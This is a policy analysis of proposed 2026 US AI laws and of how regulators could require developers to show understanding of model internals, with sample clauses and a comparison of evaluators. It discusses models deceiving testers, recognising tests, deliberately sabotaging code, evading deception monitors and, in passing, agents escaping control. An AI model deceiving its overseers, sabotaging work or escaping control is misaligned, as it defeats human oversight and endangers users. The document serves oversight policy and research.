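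Legislators may also have feared a court challenge. Critics could object to a law that blocked release as a prior restraint on speech, as they did to the Center for AI Policy's permits. Disclosure requirements carry some legal risk too. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on how they moderated certain kinds of content. Neither Newsom's veto message, as the committee quotes it, nor the passage of Hochul's message quoted by Berman and Oberfield mentions the constitution, so this explanation remains a guess.

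Copying may explain much of the similarity between the laws. New York adopted most of California's text, and CSIS found that many of the same researchers, companies and campaign groups worked on the rules in both America and Europe. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, helped write the California experts' report and was vice-chair of a group working on the European Code. Once California had settled on disclosure, other states could adopt a compromise that the industry had already accepted, without each having to decide whether developers should understand their models.

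## United States federal bills and executive action in 2026

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals on frontier models before it and had passed none. All three would let federal officials block a dangerous model, which the California and New York laws do not. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, one of the three, contains no duty to explain or predict a model's behaviour, and published accounts of the other two describe no duty to explain a model. Meanwhile, federal officials have used older powers to hold back models but have not published a standard for developers to meet.

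### Two models withdrawn under an export law

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) recounts these events and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

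According to the office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, the hacking abilities of the two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were so advanced that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down. On this account, officials acted because of what the models could do, regardless of whether Anthropic could explain them. Lieu's remedy, a bill with Rep. Moran, would require developers to have a guaranteed way to shut a model down, which they could build without understanding the model.

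The administration has not published the tests it applies. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not release information about the framework, and ARI complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that officials regularly prevent model releases on "unspecified criteria". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether studying a model's internals would improve a company's chance of approval. Officials could publish the kinds of evidence they want without publishing the test questions, which there is a case for keeping secret because a company could train its model to pass them.

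In June, Commerce kept two models off the market for nearly three weeks without publicly defining safety, let alone understanding.

### Auditors before standards

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

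In ordinary auditing, internal controls are procedures, such as rules for who may approve a release and what records the company keeps. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed all of them even if nobody there could explain the model it released.

The accord is also voluntary. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute had warned the Senate that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluation and freedom for states to go further. It called for more examination of models before companies use or release them, but did not ask developers to explain how the models work.

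### The bills compared

The table includes an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, because it would give the government the most direct access to model internals.

| Bill | When it applies | Main evidence | Power to block a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers' risk assessments, with outside audits for larger companies | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Introduced in the House, not passed |
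| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models | Evaluation by independent verifiers | Commerce Department | Put forward by Lori Trahan alone |
| MONITOR Act | Before release of an advanced model | Evaluation by independent verifiers | Commerce regulator can withhold approval | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Before internal or external deployment | Tests by government evaluators against government standards | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft, released on 2 December |
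| Risk Evaluation Act | Before commercial use, above a computing threshold | Tests in an Energy Department programme | No commercial use without taking part | Introduced in September 2025, not passed |

Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would override state AI laws. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do in cybersecurity, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Their discussion draft came out in June, and a narrower bill followed in July.

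The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release the model. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their framework, monitoring and safeguards were good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months.

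The framework has to cover how the developer decides whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". A company could meet this requirement with capability tests alone, without assessing how its model tends to behave.

The bill does cover deception after it happens. As in SB 53, a model's deception of its developer counts as a critical safety incident if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The June draft had no such provision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Loss of control over a model also counts, even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had 72 hours to report its agents' escape in July. But the report would need to give only the date, why the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use, unless the new Under Secretary for AI Security required more by regulation.

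Verifiers would judge a company by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a much looser test than the fixed limits that Wasil and colleagues suggested. For example, if a verifier values a model's benefits at $200 billion and the damage from a catastrophe at $10 trillion, the model passes if the probability of catastrophe is below 2%. That threshold is 2,000 times the example limit of 1 in 100,000 for loss of control.

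That calculation would depend heavily on understanding the model. One verifier might put the probability at 0.1%, for an expected loss of $10 billion, and pass the model, while another might put it at 5%, for an expected loss of $500 billion, and fail it. The bill does not specify which estimate to use when nobody knows enough about the model to choose between them, although a verifier must describe any limits on its ability to assess the company.

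Verifiers could ask for records, staff, systems and "all other information reasonably necessary" for their work. That probably includes weights and activations, but the bill does not name them there. A separate list in the bill names model weights, training data and source code as materials that states may not require developers to share for such assessments.

Supporters saw the bill's lack of technical detail as a strength. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for not "micromanaging model development". Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so competing verifiers will do better than fixed rules. His argument resembles Hubinger's case against writing one technique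 into a standard. But Hubinger still wanted evaluators to demand understanding by some method, which competing verifiers might not do.

### Emergency orders

The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use because of an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is defined as a "foreseeable and material" risk of harm above the same thresholds as in SB 53, and it is imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition is broader than the phrase suggests, because the risk has to exist now but the disaster need not be close. A Secretary could try to argue that a very capable model known to deceive its testers met the definition, even without evidence of a particular attack.

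A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. Judges could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The government would carry the burden of proof, as in Anthropic's draft bill, but it could act before going to court.

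These orders would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, Commerce could not have used export controls against Anthropic on that ground, though it could still have given a different reason, such as protecting a trade secret from a foreign rival.

The bill also might not have made the June decision much more open. A provisional order could easily cover a 19-day suspension, and it would require the Secretary to state only a "preliminary basis". Congress would receive a copy within three days, but the public would not. If the Secretary then rescinded the order, the published reasons would cover why the danger had passed, with redactions for security and trade secrets.

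### The proposals of December 2026

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrides stronger state laws. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, it is the least prescriptive of the three current proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This makes it closest in form to the Center for AI Policy's permits. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would formalise the administration's present approach. In September, Schiff had called putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill relies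 on independent verification organisations to evaluate models.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, wrote it with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, making it the only bipartisan proposal of the three. Evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release, and the models would have to meet government safety standards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Jacobs' office, Maloy says that developers should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That puts the burden on the developer, but a company could do extensive safety work without examining the model's internals.

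The SAFE draft would let CAISI, the federal AI standards centre, make companies specify and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, which comes close to a duty to predict. For example, a company whose current model completes 40% of a set of hard research tasks might agree that its next model will complete no more than 50%. A theory of what training will produce, which the Center for AI Policy wanted from permit applicants, would help the company keep to that limit. But the company could also test the model every few days during training and stop when it reached 50%. CAISI could instead limit inputs such as computing power, which would require no prediction.

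Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Like the liability rules in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, this would give them a financial reason to understand their models, though they could buy insurance instead.

A September draft of a Senate bill would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Like the duty in the final version of California's SB 1047, this one could become stricter as companies' normal practice improved.

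### What developers would hand over under the Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in a federal safety evaluation before their advanced models are used in interstate or foreign commerce (Nextgov/FCW, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). The Energy Department would run the programme, which would be mandatory for systems above a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

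A developer would have to give the department, on request, materials that could include the model's code, training data and weights, and details of its architecture and training. With the weights, government scientists could run the model, record its activations and look for signs that it recognised it was being tested. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have to argue that such access was reasonably necessary.

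Even so, the bill does not require developers to understand their models. A company could comply in full while handing over weights it could not explain. Any understanding would have to come from the department's scientists, who would start out knowing less about the model than the people who trained it. The bill requires developers to take part in the programme but does not set a standard their models must meet, so a worrying result would not by itself keep a model off the market.

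### State laws

The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. Those duties cover most of what SB 53 and RAISE require. The bill would also have blocked most state experiments with an understanding requirement. New York's financial regulator, for example, could not have made developers disclose what they knew about their models' internals if the disclosure concerned catastrophic risk.

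ARI objected that this would take effect immediately, while the federal system of private verifiers would take years to set up. The bill's deadlines support the objection. Commerce would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire a verifier. Large developers would not have to publish a federal safety framework until a year after the bill became law. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supported the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

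The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version would have overridden them on fewer subjects, but with no end date. Its sponsors defended it as a uniform national rule. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, preferred clear, uniform standards to a patchwork of fifty state laws. By December, the critics had largely won on this point. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and all three current proposals allow stronger state laws.

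### Open-weight models and a thinly staffed office

The June withdrawals worked because Anthropic had kept its weights private. The July FRONTIER Act also tries to reach copies that people have already downloaded. An emergency order would normally cover any version made by changing the model's weights, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, weights or "internal representations". That last phrase is the bill's only reference to the inside of a model apart from its weights, and its purpose is to trace copies. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted with them. It would probably not bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights before the order and was working alone.

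The clause could therefore worry a start-up with a legitimate product built on an open-weight model, but it would do little to stop a criminal. If the start-up worked with the original developer, an order against the original model could shut down the start-up's product even if its own version was harmless. The sponsors say they tied coverage to large investments in AI so that smaller innovators could avoid unnecessary red tape. That addresses the complaint about audits, but the emergency power has no spending threshold.

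A licensing system such as MONITOR's could be even harder on open-weight developers. They cannot recall a model once it is released, so a regulator would have good reason to demand stronger evidence before release, perhaps including evidence from the model's internals.

Other critics doubted that Commerce could run the July system. The bill's text supports the complaint in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. It establishes the Under Secretary's post in a definition and provides fees only to cover registering developers. Such an office might be able to collect reports, but judging a dispute about what a model's activations mean would require specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. Industry, by contrast, complained that the June draft's auditing and data-sharing rules were too aggressive, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan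 AI regulation bill*.

The July bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Prompted by the break-in at Hugging Face, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam had wanted the committee to amend the bill that month to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

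### Where an understanding requirement would fit

The SAFE AI Act could most easily accommodate a requirement that developers understand their models' internals, through the government's power to set safety standards. If CAISI concluded that behavioural tests could not show whether the most capable models were deceptive, it could try to write a standard requiring internal evidence for those models. Government evaluators would already be working inside the companies, so they could examine activations without taking the weights off-site.

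Such a standard might be harder to enforce than to write. The Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, but a developer would reply that failing to explain a model does not show that it is dangerous. Officials would then have to argue that ignorance about a sufficiently capable model was itself an unacceptable danger. Most of the bill's measures would also take effect only after 18 months.

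ARI's blueprint for a federal law would require developers to explain why their methods of evaluating each risk were sufficient, a duty much like the one California removed from SB 53. If the adequacy of a safeguard were disputed, development or deployment would stop until the dispute was resolved. ARI would base the thresholds for action on a model's behaviour or test results, even though it elsewhere wants companies to report what they understand of their models' internals.

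The best place for a requirement to examine model internals in the July FRONTIER Act is the clause directing the Under Secretary to set "minimum requirements for assessments". A rule under this clause could require every licensed verifier to look for internal evidence of deception and report what it could not establish. The bill would help keep the rule current, because verifiers must explain how their methods will keep pace with the technology and can lose their licences if those methods become obsolete. But a poor report would lead to recommended corrections, and the Secretary could stop the model only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

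The same bill would also allow a narrower requirement after an incident. The Under Secretary could issue regulations requiring incident reports to include an analysis of why the model acted as it did. The Secretary could also make such an explanation a condition for lifting an emergency order. But the Secretary would have to lift the order once the model no longer presented an imminent risk, so a developer that could not explain the failure might still get the order lifted by adding a reliable safeguard.

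## How a requirement could be worded and who could judge it

Anyone drafting an understanding requirement has to decide what the developer must show, when, to whom, and by what standard, and what happens if the developer fails. The main proposals and existing rules differ on all five.

| Proposal or rule | What must be shown | When | To whom | Standard | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
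| Hubinger's evaluations | Knowledge of what model training produced, and why | As capabilities grow | Evaluators | Rises with capability; no agreed test | Left open |
| Affirmative safety | Risks below set limits | Before development or deployment | Regulator | For example, 1 in 100,000 for loss of control | No approval |
| Tegmark and Omohundro's proofs | The program meets a specification | Before it runs | A proof checker in the chip | Valid proof | The program does not run |
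| Russell's red lines | The system will not cross named lines | Before release | Regulator | Convincing proof | No release |
| CAIP's 2024 bill | Forecasts, safeguards and alignment | Before training and again before deployment | Three officials | Scored criteria, no pass mark | No permit |
| Critical aircraft software | Every requirement traces to code, and back | Before certification | Aviation authority | 71 objectives | No certificate |
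| New medicines | Safety and benefit | Before sale | FDA | Controlled trials | No approval |
| Anthropic's framework | An honest account of catastrophic risk | At release and every six months | Independent evaluator and agency | No significant risk found | Fines or a block |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Remaining risks "appropriately managed" | Before release | CAISI | Recommendations only | Release can go ahead |
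| California's SB 53 | The company keeps its published promises | At release and afterwards | The public and the state | The company's own framework | Fine of up to $1 million |
| EU Act and Code | Systemic risks are acceptable | Before release | AI Office | Justification with safety margins | Fines or withdrawal |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | At least every six months | Licensed verifier | Verifier's judgment | Corrections; a block only if danger is imminent |
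| SAFE AI Act draft | The model meets federal standards | Before internal use and release | Government evaluators | Not yet written | Commerce can block |

Only Hubinger's proposal and the aircraft rule make approval depend on understanding itself, and the aircraft rule works because people wrote the code it covers. Under the others, a developer can win approval with good test results, strong safeguards, or a proof about something built around the model.

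The proposals differ most on what should happen when nobody can tell whether a model is safe. Affirmative safety and Russell's red lines would keep the model off the market. OpenAI's blueprint would let it go on sale, as would the July FRONTIER Act unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Three sample clauses

The three clauses below are the author's own illustrations. They come from no bill, and their numbers are placeholders.

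> *Disclosure.* Before deploying a model, the developer must file a statement with the regulator. The statement must list every examination the developer made of the model's weights or activations, the version examined, the known or planted flaws its methods missed, and the behaviours it could not assess. A developer that made no such examination must say so.

> The regulator must conduct a blind test by giving the developer 40 altered copies of its model, an undisclosed number of which have a hidden flaw. The developer may deploy the model only if, within 30 days, it finds at least 80% of the flawed copies and wrongly flags no more than 10% of the others.

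> *Justification.* The developer may deploy the model only if the developer shows that the model will not deliberately put security weaknesses into code it writes. The developer must base this conclusion on evidence from the model's weights or activations. Test results may support the conclusion but are not sufficient alone.

Imagine that all three apply to Larch, an invented company that sells a coding model and employs a dozen interpretability researchers.

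Larch meets the disclosure clause by reporting what its researchers examined and what they could not. They recorded activations from 40,000 coding sessions, using a version of the model from three weeks before the end of training. They also searched 20 copies of the model for flaws that colleagues had planted, and found 11. They had no way to examine projects on which the model worked for several days. A rival that files one sentence admitting it examined nothing also meets the clause.

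The easiest way to game this clause is to examine less, because a company that examines nothing has no missed flaws to report. Larch could also plant easier flaws and report that it found 18 of 20. The regulator could supply the flaws itself and make companies register each examination before starting it. Medical researchers similarly register trials in advance so that they cannot quietly drop those with unfavorable results.

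The blind test is harder. Suppose the regulator plants flaws in 20 of the 40 copies, so Larch has to find 16. If its tools find 70% of such flaws on average and never flag a sound copy, it has about a 24% chance of passing. Three attempts on fresh copies would raise that to about 56%, much as repeated applications to random panels would help a company under CAIP's bill. A company whose tools find 90% would pass on the first attempt about 96% of the time, so limiting retries would rarely hurt a competent developer.

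Larch could also cheat by comparing each copy's weights with the original weights, which it has. If the regulator had left the 20 sound copies unchanged, Larch would get a perfect score without understanding anything. To prevent this, the regulator would have to retrain the sound copies too, on harmless material. Even then, the differences would show Larch where to look, a clue it would not have for a fault that arose in ordinary training.

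Larch might pass without examining internals, since the best tool in *AuditBench* used only prompts. A legislature that wanted evidence from internals could have the regulator give Larch recorded activations but no way to prompt the copies. Larch would probably use AI agents to study the activations, and those agents might run on the model it wanted to release. If that model were deceptive, the test of whether such models can be detected would rely partly on its own output.

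For the justification clause, Larch submits three findings. A monitor trained to detect deceptive intent raised no alerts during two million coding tasks. Suppressing the activations associated with recognising a test did not lead the model to sabotage any code. The researchers found no internal feature associated with sabotage.

A careful regulator would have to refuse, since the monitor may have raised no alarm because it misses this kind of sabotage, and the suppression may not have worked. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in its research agenda that no method of intervening in a model's internal representations has yet proved to be a reliable, central technique. Larch's competitors would fail for the same reasons.

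A less careful regulator might accept a behavioural argument with a long appendix about activations attached. Larch could also keep adjusting the model's training until the monitor stopped flagging it, or lobby for the requirement to cover a narrower behaviour, such as never inserting one particular kind of bug. Because the wording includes "deliberately", Larch could also call any weakness that came to light an accident.

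### When nobody can pass

If the justification clause applied to every frontier model today, it would amount to a ban, as critics said of affirmative safety. Officials would then face great pressure to grant waivers.

Legislatures sometimes set standards that no company can yet meet. In 1970 Congress required American carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90% within roughly five years, although they had no proven way to do it. Regulators and Congress later granted extensions, but carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to most new cars in the 1975 model year. Inspectors could measure exhaust to see how far the companies still had to go, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for the claim that a model will never sabotage code.

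A drafter could instead write a fallback into the clause. Until the regulator certified that a reliable method existed, Larch could sell its model with extra controls, such as human review of all code for hospitals and power grids. Europe's aviation regulator takes a similar approach when developers cannot adequately explain an AI system's inner workings. The fallback could become permanent, because no company would gain by inventing the method that ended it. Tightening the controls every year would give companies a reason to try.

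If every developer failed the blind test, the regulator could not tell whether their tools were poor or the flaws it had planted were impossible to find. It would therefore need a reference team that had already reached the pass mark under the same conditions.

### The possible judges

| Judge | Staff or budget | Legal powers over developers | Access to weights | Interpretability expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
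| US centre (CAISI) | About $10 million a year | None of its own | By agreement | Little published |
| UK AISI | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | None | By agreement | Has researchers working on model internals |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand evidence, seek fines and order withdrawal | Can seek it by law | Can appoint outside experts |
| Licensed private evaluators | No established market | Only what a law or contract gives them | Varies | Some specialist groups |
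| Courts | No technical staff | Binding orders | Can order disclosure in a case | Depend on experts |
| International body | Does not exist | None | None | Could borrow national staff |

Most American proposals give a large role to CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million in funding for the centre in the 2026 financial year, including part of a loan, and estimates that it needs $26 million for a minimal version of its present tasks and $84 million for all of them. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 people but no computers. A budget presentation by NIST (2026), the centre's parent agency, shows a request for $28 million for 2027.

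Apart from money, the centre's remit is also a difficulty. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its work as voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations and help with voluntary standards. Its evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, which suits capability tests much better than a search for deception. The centre must also guard American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation, a duty that fits poorly with a role in which it might have to refuse American companies permission to release their models.

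The centre's independence is also in doubt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and that his successor resigned a few months later. According to two former officials, the White House has asked staff to report to it informally. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the White House about reports that the centre was under orders to stop publishing its test findings. A bill to establish the centre in law passed a House committee that month, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If enacted, the bill would make the centre harder to abolish but would not necessarily let it compel companies to do anything.

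The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best equipped of the government bodies for the blind test. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities, and in October HM Treasury announced a further £120 million for it, without giving a period (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute's job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* describes work on finding misalignment with probes and sparse autoencoders, and on reviewing companies' safety cases. A judge of Larch's evidence would need similar skills.

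But the institute depends on companies' goodwill. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without giving the institute its usual early access. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that later that month the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days. Only legislation could give the institute a right to test models. Britain's AI minister promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary" against AI threats, but did not announce such a right (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

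It is also unclear how much the institute knows about how companies train their models. It advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their methods only in general terms. But a judge needs more detail to decide whether Larch trained its model to avoid setting off a monitor.

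The EU AI Office, by contrast, has strong legal powers, including fines, but its 125 or so staff in 2025 included lawyers, economists and administrators, and they were also responsible for the rest of the AI Act. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and a scientific panel can alert the office to dangerous models. The office could therefore hire people to run a blind test even if it could not design one itself. It would still need a legal basis for a pass mark, since neither the Act nor the Code sets a pass mark for finding hidden flaws.

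American courts can order a company to hand over evidence, and judges can appoint their own experts. In patent disputes, the two sides' experts often read secret source code on an isolated computer in a locked room, an arrangement that could also work for activations. A court is well suited to deciding whether Larch lied in its disclosure statement, but less suited to choosing between two experts' accounts of what it means when a monitor raises no alarm, particularly if a dangerous model stays on sale during the case. In urgent cases, ARI would let senior officials halt a model at once. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

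No international body can inspect AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count institutes similar to Britain's in ten other countries, so an international body could borrow staff and share the work of making flawed copies. It would still need a treaty to see any weights. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to reach a deal on AI in 2027. It also reports the UK institute's view that there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems. An international inspectorate would have the same scientific problem as a national one, and would also need countries to agree.

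### Who pays the evaluators

Private evaluators could do much of the work, but their clients would be the companies they judge. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on assessments by the companies or by vendors they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Banks try to solve a similar problem internally by using reviewers who have no stake in the result, but unlike private evaluators, those reviewers don't risk losing a client.

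ARI would have government examiners do all the examinations at first, because it thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. Later, a government examiner and a private verifier chosen by the developer would both examine the developer for each kind of risk. If the market matured, a second private verifier, assigned by the government, could replace the government examiner. The government would still do some of the examinations in every field so that it could repeat private work, and it alone would decide whether a developer's safety framework was good enough.

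Under ARI's plan, developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator. Verifiers would rotate, and no developer could supply more than a set share of a verifier's revenue. The revenue cap would be difficult to apply with only about five frontier developers. At 20%, a verifier that worked only for frontier developers would need all five as clients, in equal shares. At 10%, a verifier would have to earn at least half its revenue elsewhere.

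Government examiners have conflicts of interest too. Most people who understand the internals of frontier models have worked for a frontier developer or could earn far more at one. The UK institute pays employees below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and some of the institute's staff turned down packages worth millions. An examiner who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to avoid offending developers. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, which removed one conflict at considerable personal cost. The British government has since accepted up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a separate biosecurity laboratory. A government that relies on a company's gifts may be slower to act on the institute's findings, even though the gifts do not compromise the findings themselves.

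### Secrets and borrowed tools

Someone judging internal evidence needs much more sensitive access than someone who only sends prompts. A regulator that stored the weights of five developers would be a more tempting target for thieves than any one developer. It could instead run its own analysis program in the developer's data centre and take away only the results. But the developer's engineers would control the machines and could in principle supply activations from a better-behaved model.

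The regulator could compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the model it examined with the one Larch had registered for release. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the weights, and changing even one weight would almost certainly change it. Larch's servers might still run a different model later, so the regulator would also need spot checks. The British government has promised to support research on verifying companies' claims about how they develop and test AI.

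Trade secrets create a separate problem for the disclosure clause. In her markup of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan warns that if developers may redact security details and proprietary information, they could withhold almost anything. She suggests that they also file a complete, confidential version with a regulator, who could check the redactions and settle disputes.

RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, defines a third-party evaluation as one done by an organisation distinct from the developer. An evaluator can meet that definition and still depend on the developer's tools. For example, Larch might lend the regulator its sparse autoencoder and the monitor it trained to detect deception. If Larch had used the same monitor to adjust the model's training, the regulator would probably miss whatever that training had taught the model to hide.

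The regulator could test a borrowed tool on planted flaws that Larch had never seen, or build its own tool. Building one for a frontier model requires access to many activations and a lot of computing power. The UK institute might manage this, but a centre with a budget of $10 million a year would struggle. Either could practise on open-weight models, although skill with those may not carry over to Larch's models.

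### Fixed tests and moving standards

Congress could write every detail of the blind test into law, including the kinds of flaw it covers. Developers would know what to expect, and an administration friendly to them could not quietly lower the pass mark. But developers would also train their tools on the listed flaws, and within a year or two a high score might be weak evidence that the tools can find others.

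An agency could change the test more easily than Congress could. Khan notes, however, that American agencies have to consult the public and give reasons before they change binding requirements. This protects companies from arbitrary changes and the public from private deals, but it takes time. Definitions can take even longer, and "understanding" would hardly be easier to define than a reportable cyber incident. Congress passed a law on reporting such incidents in 2022, and Khan found that officials still had no settled definition of one four years later.

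The work could be divided by how quickly each part needs to change. Congress would set the aim and the minimum pass mark. The agency would issue rules on how to run the test, and examiners would secretly choose new flaws each year without needing a new law. Developers could appeal a flaw they thought unfair, but only after the test, and examiners would then retire it.

ARI would have the regulator review its standards on a fixed cycle and never let the level of protection fall. Technical requirements could still change, so developers could, for instance, switch to a new method if it found as many flaws as examining activations did. This avoids one fault of CAIP's 2024 bill, which made even outdated rules hard to remove.

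A rising standard also affects what companies are willing to reveal. Under ARI's plan, a developer that demonstrates a stronger safety measure can prompt the regulator to demand more from everyone. Larch might publish a better detection method if it expected its rivals to struggle with it, but withhold it if the higher standard would delay its own next model. Basing the pass mark on results from independent teams would reduce this problem, though the teams would need access to recent models.

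The regulator would also need to tell whether scores had risen because tools had improved or because that year's flaws were easier. It could reuse a few secret flaws each year for comparison, but each reuse would raise the risk of a leak, especially with staff moving between the regulator and the companies.

The justification clause could take effect when detection methods reach a set standard instead of on a fixed date. It might apply to coding models one year after two independent teams, using different tools, had each found 95% of planted sabotage in blind tests in two consecutive years. The clause would extend to other behaviours as methods for detecting them reached the same standard. Developers could delay this by refusing to give the teams access to their models, so the law would have to guarantee that access. Even a 95% detection rate would fall well short of showing that a model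 will never sabotage code, so the regulator would have to state how much doubt it would accept.
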